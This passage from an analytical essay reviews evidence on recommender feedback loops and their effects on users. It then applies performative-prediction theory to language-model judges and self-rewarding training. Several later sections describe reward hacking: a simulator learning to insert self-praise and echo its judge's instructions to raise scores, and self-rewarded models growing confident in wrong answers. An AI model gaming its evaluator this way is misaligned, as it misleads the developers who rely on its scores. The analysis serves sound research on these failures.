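The first premise of the argument from precedent is that feedback loops in real recommenders caused narrowing. Simulations show that this can happen, but researchers have to study real users to find out whether it did, and how much. Their studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: the variety of what one person consumes, how alike different people become, people's political attitudes, and their satisfaction.

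Each user's consumption can become more varied while users become more alike. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine a platform where four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each user's variety doubles while the differences between users disappear. Similarly, people's reading could narrow considerably without any change in their politics.

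### Variety for one person

The longest record comes from MovieLens. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) drew on 17 years of its data, according to Communications of the ACM. The researchers used the tags on films to measure how similar the films in each user's history were. According to GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the site, they dropped each user's first 15 ratings because MovieLens had picked those films to learn a newcomer's taste. They also dropped the next three months of ratings, partly because new members may be rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared "followers", who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with users who never took any.

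The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films that users rated. But users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than users who ignored them, and rated films more highly, so the narrowing alone is not evidence of a filter bubble. Nguyen's explanation was that people avoid the risk of trying an unfamiliar film. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) gives a similar explanation, based on a simulation in which users narrow even without a recommender.

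However, these users' own choices determined which group they were in. People who accept suggestions may already be more curious, and that alone could slow their narrowing. The comparison also excludes everyone who took recommendations in fewer than half of their blocks, so it doesn't show whether narrowing falls steadily as people follow more recommendations.

Spotify's experiment avoids self-selection. In April and May 2019, it covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast in the app. All of them saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. One group's shelf held ten podcasts that a neural network chose, based mainly on the user's music listening. The other group's shelf held the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

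Holtz and colleagues measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of a user's podcast listening in each of 13 categories. A user who listens to only one category scores 0, and one who splits their listening equally between two categories scores 0.69. Personalised lists raised the number of podcasts played by 28.90%. Among users who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalised lists than with lists of popular podcasts.

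Across all users, though, entropy was 21.16% higher with personalised lists, because a user who plays nothing scores zero and personalisation led more people to play something. The figure for listeners alone is closer to what people mean by narrowing, but personalisation changed who listened, so that figure compares two different sets of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to pick out people who would have listened with either list. For them, personalisation lowered entropy by 0.070.

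That estimate is based on very little listening. The users who listened only because of the personalised list played about 1.5 podcasts each on average, and the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed one. With so few podcasts, the categories producers choose for their shows matter a lot, since a single podcast with two categories scores 0.69. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from listeners choosing podcasts with fewer categories.

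The lists also stayed fixed for the two weeks, so the experiment shows that personalisation can reduce variety without a feedback loop, but not what happens when the recommender learns from the resulting listening. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some vanished. This is weak evidence about lasting change, because Spotify briefly removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May.

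Holtz and colleagues describe two other field experiments with conflicting results. Claussen, Peukert and Sen found that personalisation on a news site reduced the variety of what each person read, even in sections that the site did not personalise. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations increased the variety of each person's purchases or left it unchanged.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the default feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the default ranking had apparently narrowed the mix of political sources and viewpoints.

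*Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the Facebook studies, points to a result in the same paper's supplement, where ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources. Both findings can be true, because the chronological feed contained more political content overall. The commentary also argues that measuring segregation by website is misleading. A highly partisan YouTube video can count as moderate because the site's overall audience is mixed. When researchers classified individual links instead, ranking made no difference to segregation.

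A newer experiment on X found a different pattern. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, taken together, the share was 54.2% in ranked feeds and 52.4% in chronological feeds. Ranking therefore made Democrats' feeds somewhat more mixed and the other group's feeds slightly more one-sided. In both groups, however, ranking boosted political activists from the user's own side more than those from the other side.

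### Sameness across people

Spotify's personalised podcast lists made listeners less alike. Holtz and colleagues compared each listener's mix of podcast categories with the average mix, and found that the spread was 5.96% greater with personalised lists. Listening was also less concentrated on a few podcasts, and the Gini coefficient among the top 1,000 fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

This result is consistent with the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which popularity ranking made random pairs of users more alike than any other method did. Spotify's control group saw whatever was popular among similar users, so replacing that list with personal ones should make people less alike. Personal lists might still make people more alike than having no recommender would, but the Spotify experiment couldn't test this because it had no group without recommendations.

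Lee and Hosanagar found less diversity across buyers as a whole, the opposite of the Spotify result. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm, the setting and the measure. Earlier work counted sales of individual products, while theirs counted categories. If two people each listen to a different true-crime podcast, they have nothing in common when podcasts are counted individually but are identical when counted by category.

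### Political attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that three months of chronological feeds did not significantly change users' positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one). The change was still large enough to substantially reduce the time people spent on both platforms.

This null result is narrower than it first appears. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* that a chronological feed is an odd substitute for a ranked one. People have joined groups and followed pages on the assumption that ranking will filter the posts. Without ranking they get all of them, including those from the most active accounts. The experiment therefore compared one kind of ranking with no ranking, and a platform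 that wanted a varied feed wouldn't build either.

The ranked feed also changed during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

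The two figures use different definitions of "untrustworthy" and cover periods that don't match exactly, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. The emergency changes could still explain a considerable part of the gap. They also matter for the results on attitudes, because the control group was using an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team included Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, who had simulated how the recommender loop makes users alike. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations, watching up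 to five videos in all. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video and one took the opposite side. The balanced version offered two from each side.

On average, the slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12. They had little effect on policy attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing some people a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos, and found no effect compared with a series of constant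 extremity.

The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. The first video's slant had some detectable effects on moderates, so the survey questions could register a change. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations did not adapt to each person's viewing history. The experiments therefore could not test whether a system that keeps learning about someone has a larger effect.

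Switching on X's ranking algorithm did change users' attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 who finished had used the ranked feed beforehand. The experiment therefore tested both switching the ranking on for people who had used the chronological feed and switching it off for people who had used the ranked one.

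Switching X's ranking algorithm on moved participants towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, and neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where Roland Hodler works, suggested in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

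The researchers think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it did not significantly change whom they followed, so posts from accounts they had found through the ranking could keep appearing in their chronological feeds. In a smaller sample, the researchers also checked what participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people the experiment had moved to the ranked feed.

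This is the clearest evidence from a randomised study that a recommender can shape the records that determine what a user sees later. X pushed conservative content to both sides, so the result is not narrowing in the simple sense. The result also has a competing explanation, which is that users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did may react differently from other users. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still contribute.

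### Satisfaction

Evidence on satisfaction is thin because most of these studies measure use. MovieLens users who followed recommendations rated films more highly, but they had chosen to follow them, so the recommendations may not explain the higher ratings. Spotify's personalised shelf got people to play more podcasts, but that doesn't show they enjoyed them more. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, a recommender that maximises this week's plays could lose the company subscribers later.

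Turning on X's ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on participants' life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a crude measure of whether a feed is good, since many other things affect it. Still, the result shows why rising engagement cannot stand in for a measure of what users get out of the system.

### Users' choices or the algorithm

Some researchers conclude that users' own choices cause most of the narrowing and that fears about algorithms were overstated. Grossmann (2023) presents four studies of Facebook and Instagram this way in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on all four. The MovieLens result best supports this view, because people who ignored the recommender narrowed more than people who used it. In the YouTube-style experiments, liberals and conservatives watched videos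 from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than random choice would produce, whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted. If people narrow on their own, a narrow feed may show only that the recommender has learned their taste.

Defenders of this reading can also answer the complaint that the experiments were too short. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published their work and found that the median exposure to a persuasive message was 101 seconds, yet some of those experiments changed opinions on entrenched issues. If 23 minutes of slanted recommendations does much less, recommendations are probably a weak form of persuasion, at least on the two issues tested.

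Other researchers reply that a short experiment on a mature platform cannot detect a loop that has run for years. People who switch off a ranked feed keep the habits and follows they acquired under it, so the experiment compares two groups that the algorithm has already influenced. The results on X fit this account well. An experiment that randomises individuals also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. If creators have learned from the ranking to make more partisan videos, both groups see those videos, so comparing the groups will miss the effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they held the supply of videos largely fixed.

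Small effects may also add up, depending on how long each one lasts. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's vast user base and over time. Suppose a month of slanted recommendations moves someone by 0.01 on Liu's attitude scale, which is too little for the experiments to detect reliably. If every shift lasts, the total after a year is 0.12, more than twice the largest effect of slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues found. If half of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.02, but a short experiment would produce the same result in both cases.

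Neither reading has direct evidence about retraining, which the first premise names as the cause.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Recommendations during the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Years of ratings | Users who ignored recommendations (not randomised) | Live system |
| Holtz and colleagues | Two weeks | Popular podcasts | Fixed in advance |
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | Chronological feed | Live system, with emergency changes on Facebook |
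| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Balanced recommendations | Set by the researchers, not personalised |
| Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues | Seven weeks | Chronological feed | Live system |

The studies of live systems compare people who use a recommender with people who don't. None of them compares a recommender that learns from its own effects with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Chaney and colleagues made that comparison in simulation.

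### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A platform could randomly give new users either personalised or unpersonalised recommendations from their first day, then follow them for years. Both groups should narrow at about the same rate if users' own choices cause most of the narrowing, but the gap between them should widen over time if the feedback loop matters. The experiment should start with new users because existing users have already formed habits under the algorithm.

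Testing the effect of retraining would require two copies of the same recommender, each serving its own randomly chosen users. One copy would learn from responses to its own recommendations, and the other from responses to items picked at random. If the first copy reduced variety more, training on data the recommender had selected itself would be a cause of narrowing on a real platform. Freezing the second copy instead would be a worse test, because it would fall behind as new items arrived and might differ for that reason alone.

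A platform would have to randomise whole countries or language communities to detect changes in what creators make and what friends share. If the effect on communities were much larger than the effect on individuals, ordinary experiments would have been missing most of it. Similar effects would greatly weaken the argument from long-run, population-wide change.

Researchers could test the explanation based on follows separately, by taking users who agree to switch off a ranked feed and randomly removing some of the accounts they had followed because of it. If attitudes moved back only after the accounts were gone, follows would explain why switching off the ranking had so little effect. If attitudes stayed where they were, either the users themselves would have changed or the ranking would have had little to do with the change.

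These trials need a platform's cooperation. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough participants for experiments that required less than half an hour of viewing, and they doubt that controlled studies could ever detect much smaller effects. Facebook's emergency changes show that researchers also need a record of what the algorithm was doing, because a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling them.

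Until someone runs such trials, the first premise is too strong as a historical claim. The precedent can support a weaker premise, that self-reinforcing narrowing has been demonstrated in simulation and that real recommenders have changed what people consume and whom they follow, with effects that vary by outcome and platform. Developers who train agents on judges therefore have a reason to test for the same mechanism, but they can't use the precedent to predict how strong it will be.

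## Stable is not the same as good: what convergence shows

When a platform retrains its recommender on clicks that the last version helped produce, the new recommender influences the next round of clicks. Repeated retraining can keep changing the recommender forever, or it can reach a version that further retraining leaves unchanged. Theoretical work from 2026 shows that retraining settles down under much weaker conditions than earlier theorems required, which is a strong reply to people who expect runaway loops. But a loop can settle on a bad model. This matters for language-model judges because developers may assume that a judge is accurate once it has stopped changing.

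### Stable points and optimal points

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, according to the standard definition in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for its loss on an example *z*. A stable point θₛ and an optimal point θₒ satisfy

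θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θₛ)

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

An engineer tests a model for stability by checking whether any other model would better fit the data the current model produced. If none would, retraining returns the same model. To test whether the model is optimal, the engineer has to evaluate each candidate on the data that candidate would produce, then compare the results.

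Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature *X*, either +1 or −1, shows which way the coin leans. The forecaster chooses θ and gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θ*X*, while the true probability is 1/2 + *mX* + εθ*X*, where *m* is the coin's lean without the forecast's influence and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Retraining on data from a model θ gives a new θ of *m* + εθ, so the stable point is *m*/(1 − ε), while the optimal point is *m*/(1 − 2ε).

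Suppose *m* = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The stable point is then about 0.14 and the optimal point is 0.25. When *X* is +1, the stable model forecasts a 64% chance of heads, and heads comes up 64% of the time. The optimal model forecasts a 75% chance, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its forecasts are too extreme, yet its expected squared error is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because the exaggeration moves the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict.

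An optimal point is optimal only by the measure in the loss function. A recommender could get closer to such a point by making its users more predictable, whether or not they were better off.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is much easier to check. One round of retraining shows whether a model is stable, but proving it optimal means ruling out every other possible model, each on the data it would produce. Developers can therefore see during training that a model has stopped changing without learning whether a better one exists.

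### When retraining converges

The original convergence theorem requires the model's influence on the data to be weak. Perdomo and colleagues call the data ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance *d* shifts the distribution by at most ε*d*. They also assume that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ, and that its gradient changes at no more than a fixed rate *L* as the parameters or the data change. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ε*L*/γ. When ε < γ/*L*, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model. The stable and optimal points are also close together when influence is weak, because the bound on the distance between them is proportional to ε.

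Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining moves the prediction back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, and no model is stable. Traffic forecasts can behave similarly, since drivers crowd onto whichever road is forecast to be fast.

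Sudden jumps of this kind are common. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of Wisconsin schools, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help and so sharply change the outcome.

They show that learners can still reach stability if they mix several models. Their theorem covers any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss over a long run ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The learner keeps every model from the run and picks one at random for each prediction. No single model would do better on average on the data this mixture produces, however strongly the models influence the data. In the example with the jump at 1/2, retraining on all past data gives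 models that approach 1/2, which is also the optimal point.

Finding such a mixture can take many model replacements. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method needs roughly *d* log(1/ε) replacements, where *d* is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small. For a judge with billions of parameters, that worst-case number is far more replacements than anyone could make. The usual proofs that a learner has no regret also assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

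Still, under the theorem, a learner can reach a stable mixture no matter how its predictions distort the data, so stability is poor evidence that the distortion was harmless.

### The case that retraining finds quality

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that outcomes contain a component that does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a video, and calls it a stable signal. Under suitable conditions, retraining converges to the direction of that signal even if the model's influence is much larger. This is the best reply to the fear of runaway loops because it does not require the model's influence to be weak.

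In the basic version, the average watch time for a video *x* is

α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*ₜ(*x*)

where *f*\* is the quality, *f*ₜ is the watch time that the current model predicts, and α and β are the strengths of the signal and of the model's influence. The platform then trains the next model to minimise

E[(*f*(*X*) − *Y*)² + δ*f*(*X*)²]

where *Y* is the observed watch time. The second term is a penalty on large predictions, a standard form of regularisation that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it limits how far the model can amplify its own influence.

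With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the platform can choose the best prediction for each video separately. If a video's average watch time is *w*, the best prediction *a* minimises (*a* − *w*)² + δ*a*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* = *w*/(1 + δ), so the update rule is

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ)/(1 + δ)

A stable point leaves *f* unchanged, so (1 + δ)*f* = α*f*\* + β*f*, which gives

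*f* = α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β)

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. Engineers can always make δ large enough to meet this condition. At the stable point, every prediction is the same multiple of quality, so the ranking is correct even if the predicted watch times are wrong.

To illustrate the penalty's effect, suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 0.5, but the first model mistakenly prefers B. The model's influence is three times as strong as the signal's (α = 1, β = 3).

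| Rounds of retraining | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 6 | B, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 13 | 33.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Long run | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Without the penalty, the first model's mistake grows along with everything else, and B stays ahead forever. The penalty makes the mistake fade, so A overtakes B in the third round.

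For systems that use only the order of the scores, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. If the influence is positive and equally strong for all items, the ranking then approaches the order of quality from almost any starting model. In his example, a click on a platform is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. With those proportions, the basic model with no penalty removes a tenth of the remaining error each round, so removing 99% of it would take 44 rounds. That could be a year or more for a platform that replaces its model a few dozen times a year.

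Hardt's formula also gives a bad stable point. With no penalty and an influence above 1, the stable point is α*f*\*/(1 − β), a negative multiple of quality. It ranks the best video last, and its predictions come true because the model's influence outweighs the signal. Retraining moves away from this point. But Hardt also shows how to calculate the stable point directly from two rounds of updates, and an engineer who set the model to that point would get the ranking exactly backwards.

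The result depends on every item continuing to appear in the data. The model may change how often users see each video, but it must never stop showing one entirely. If a recommender never shows an item, or an agent has stopped producing a type of answer, there is no new evidence about the quality of that item or type of answer.

The result is also compatible with the degeneracy theorems of Jiang and colleagues. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, basic performative prediction has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. In Jiang and colleagues' model, each exposure has a lasting effect on users, and their interests can keep changing after the recommender has stopped. Hardt allows the signal and the influence to vary over time, and proves convergence if both settle down and the penalty is large enough. If they keep varying, there may be no single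 stable point.

### When influence differs between outputs

The ranking is safe in Hardt's basic model because influence is equally strong for every item. He also works out what happens when it varies. If *s*(*x*) is the stable signal for an output *x* and β(*x*) is the influence on it, the stable point without a penalty is

*f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*)/(1 − β(*x*))

Every output now has its own multiplier, and the scores need not follow the signal.

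In this example, developers retrain a judge on human ratings, and the raters can see the current judge's score. The example and its numbers are invented and do not come from Hardt's paper. One kind of answer is plain and correct. Raters can check it themselves, so the judge's score has little influence on them. This kind has a signal of 1.0 and an influence of 0.2. The other kind is showy and weaker, but hard to check, so raters rely on the score. It has a signal of 0.6 and an influence of 0.6. The judge's score for each kind starts at zero.

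| Rounds of retraining | Plain, correct answer | Showy answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Long run | 1.0/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 | 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.50 |

Both influences are well below 1 and both scores converge, but the judge ends at its only stable point, where it prefers the worse answer. The ranking is still correct after three rounds, so a test at that stage would have missed the problem.

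A large enough penalty fixes this example. The stable scores become 1.0/(0.8 + δ) and 0.6/(0.4 + δ), and the plain answer wins if δ is above 0.2. But the required penalty depends on quantities the developers don't know. If the showy answer's signal were 0.9 instead of 0.6, δ would have to exceed 3.2.

The penalty also works by shrinking scores, which helps only if smaller scores have less influence. They may have less influence on a rater who sees the number. But if a recommender shows the ten highest-scoring items, halving every score doesn't change the list. Halving also has no effect on an agent trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores several answers to the same question, because GRPO then rescales those scores by their average and spread.

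Hardt's other remedy, rescaling the scores after each round, does not reliably help either. Suppose the judge rescales its two scores so that their squares add up to 1. With signals of 1.0 and 0.6, the scores settle at about 0.76 for the plain answer and 0.65 for the showy one, which is the right order. With the same influences but signals a tenth as large, they settle at about 0.22 and 0.98, which is the wrong order. So in this example the remedy fails when the signal is weak compared with the influence, which is where Hardt's theorem for equal influence is most impressive.

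Developers could instead try to measure the influence. In Hardt's model without a penalty, dividing one change in an output's score by the previous change gives the influence on that output. The showy answer's score rises by 0.60 and then by 0.36, so the influence is 0.6, and an engineer could use that to calculate the answer's true signal, which is also 0.6. However, the calculation requires precise averages, and Hardt points out that the ratio no longer isolates the influence if the signal or the influence changes over time.

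### A constant bias is also a stable signal

Hardt's definition requires only that the signal be independent of the model, not that it measure quality. If the people or the language model supplying the labels always favour long answers by the same amount, that preference is part of the stable signal. With a bias *b*(*x*) and equal influence, the stable point is

*f*(*x*) = (α*f*\*(*x*) + *b*(*x*))/(1 + δ − β)

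Retraining multiplies quality and bias by the same factor and so preserves the bias exactly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a concise answer is worth 1.0 and a padded one 0.8, but the labeller adds 0.4 for padding. The labeller then scores them 1.0 and 1.2, and the padded answer wins at every strength of penalty. Inferring the stable signal from two rounds of updates would recover the labeller's scores, not the true values. Retraining can't separate the labeller's preference for padding from the quality of the answer, because both stay the same when the model changes. To separate them, developers need evidence from a source that doesn't share the bias.

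A frozen judge, such as the language model that labels captions in ONI, is the limiting case. Its verdicts do not depend on the agent, and all of its errors are part of the stable signal.

### With no outside signal, a loop confirms itself

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real text and the previous model's output. If a fraction λ of each new training set is model output, each round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by λ. With 10% fresh real text, that distance halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old generated text in the training pool and only a tenth of each new addition is real, the distance shrinks much more slowly, roughly as *t*^−0.1, where *t* is the number of rounds. Halving it then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

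If there is no fresh text at all, λ is 1 and the model doesn't move. Every model is then a stable point, whatever its quality. (This assumes unlimited samples. With finite ones, model collapse can set in.)

Self-rewarding training is closer to this last case, because the agent is its own judge and so the judge is adaptive. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees for such training and presents them as a theory of how language models can improve their alignment without outside feedback. The value of these guarantees depends on the reward and on the theorem's exact conclusion.

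The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, so an answer gets a higher reward simply because the model was already more likely to give it. Fu and colleagues treat this as a proxy for the model's own assessment of quality, but nobody checks the answer. Their main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ, where δ is now any chosen margin. The bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples per round, and the effect of a starting model with low confidence fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem therefore shows that the model becomes confident, and it would hold equally well if the model's answers were wrong.

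Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the early rounds aim to make the model more consistent with itself rather than to fit an external preference. They describe a later stage of efficient learning, but the guarantee for that stage still concerns the model's own top response. They also assume that the model's confidence in that response stays above some minimum throughout training, and that the response keeps a clear lead over the second-ranked response.

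The ideal version of their update shows why no correction takes place. It raises the probability of every response to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and the power is 2, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds. The order of the answers never changes. The update penalizes moving away from a reference model, but the reference is the model from the previous round, so it moves along with the agent and only slows the process.

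*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for majority voting, where the agent answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The proof assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that each update makes it more likely. Its probability then converges to 1, whether it is right or wrong.

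They tested this by training a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 math problems. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate tests fell. Changing the settings affected when this happened but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate experiment with a related reward based on the model's confidence, they trained on 25 problems one at a time. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it had started with.

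Self-reward can still be useful when a model's confident answers are mostly right, which explains the early gains. He et al. also found that training a model on problems where it was confidently wrong could correct its answers to other problems. Their analysis covers only tasks with a definite final answer, such as a number, so it doesn't show whether all systems in which a language model grades its own open-ended writing would fail, or how soon.

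In the most extreme collapse, a model gives the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces this to parameters that all the questions share, because confidence in each question's first answer does not explain it alone. Suppose every question has two possible answers, plus and minus. Some parameters affect only one question, while a shared one pushes all of them towards plus or all towards minus. With *N* questions in training, a question's own parameter receives 1/*N* of the training signal, so each question takes longer to settle as *N* grows. The shared parameter receives the signal from all of them, and its growth rate does not depend on *N*. Above a critical number of questions, the shared push overturns individual answers before they settle.

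In Ding's model with three votes per question, a small shared push grows while the questions are undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%, but dies away if the model starts out more confident. He tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for spreading answers evenly removed the simplest shared push, but the network then collapsed in another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

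If a model gives the same answer to every question, every vote is unanimous and the model earns the maximum reward. Under GRPO it also stops learning, because GRPO learns from differences in reward and all its answers now get the same one. The model is stable, but it is right only on questions where that answer happens to be correct.

### A rule that does not read the praise

He et al. recommend rewards that come from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or checking a formal proof. A compiler's rules stay the same as the agent improves. Their evidence is preliminary and comes from self-verification, which relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. Models trained with it kept improving, without the collapse seen under majority voting and confidence-based rewards.

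Programs can check many tasks only in part. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to simulate computer environments. The model predicts what a terminal, a search engine or a phone screen would show next, given a command and the history so far. This simulator corresponds to the agent here, since it is the model being trained. A separate language model judges each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and these marks combine into a score from 5 to 25. The paper describes no updates to this judge during training, so it was apparently frozen.

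The simulator learned to praise its own output by adding statements to its predicted screens that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. In Hardt's terms, the judge's bias toward praise was part of the stable signal, so more training against the same judge could only have reinforced the self-praise.

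The team responded with three changes. For some training examples, a program now checks the prediction and awards either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's scores with the program's in a 9 to 1 ratio. The team also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, as when a command prints a file, so praise in that output earns nothing. Finally, the software now passes the judge only the predicted screen, without the simulator's reasoning. The team reports that training with the combined reward converged stably and calls the program's verdict an anchor against reward hacking. Because the team made all three changes, its account does not show how much the program contributed on its own.

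The ratio suggests that the program alone could not have tied training to accuracy. If the ratio means that the judge's score has a 90% weight on examples that have both, praise that raises that score by 5 points adds 4.5 to the reward, while failing the program's check lowers it by 2.5. An agent could then gain reward from praise even when the praise caused the prediction to fail. On examples without a program, the check has no direct effect. An anchor of this kind guarantees that some of the signal concerns accuracy, but its weight and coverage determine whether accuracy or the judge's taste has more influence on where training settles.

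## When the learner can change its evaluator

A recommender can change its users as a side effect, without being rewarded for it. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, for example, the Oracle recommender moved users' interests quickly although it took no account of later clicks. But when engineers train a recommender to maximise clicks over the next month, moving a user towards tastes that are easy to serve increases those clicks, so training will strengthen whichever recommendations do this.

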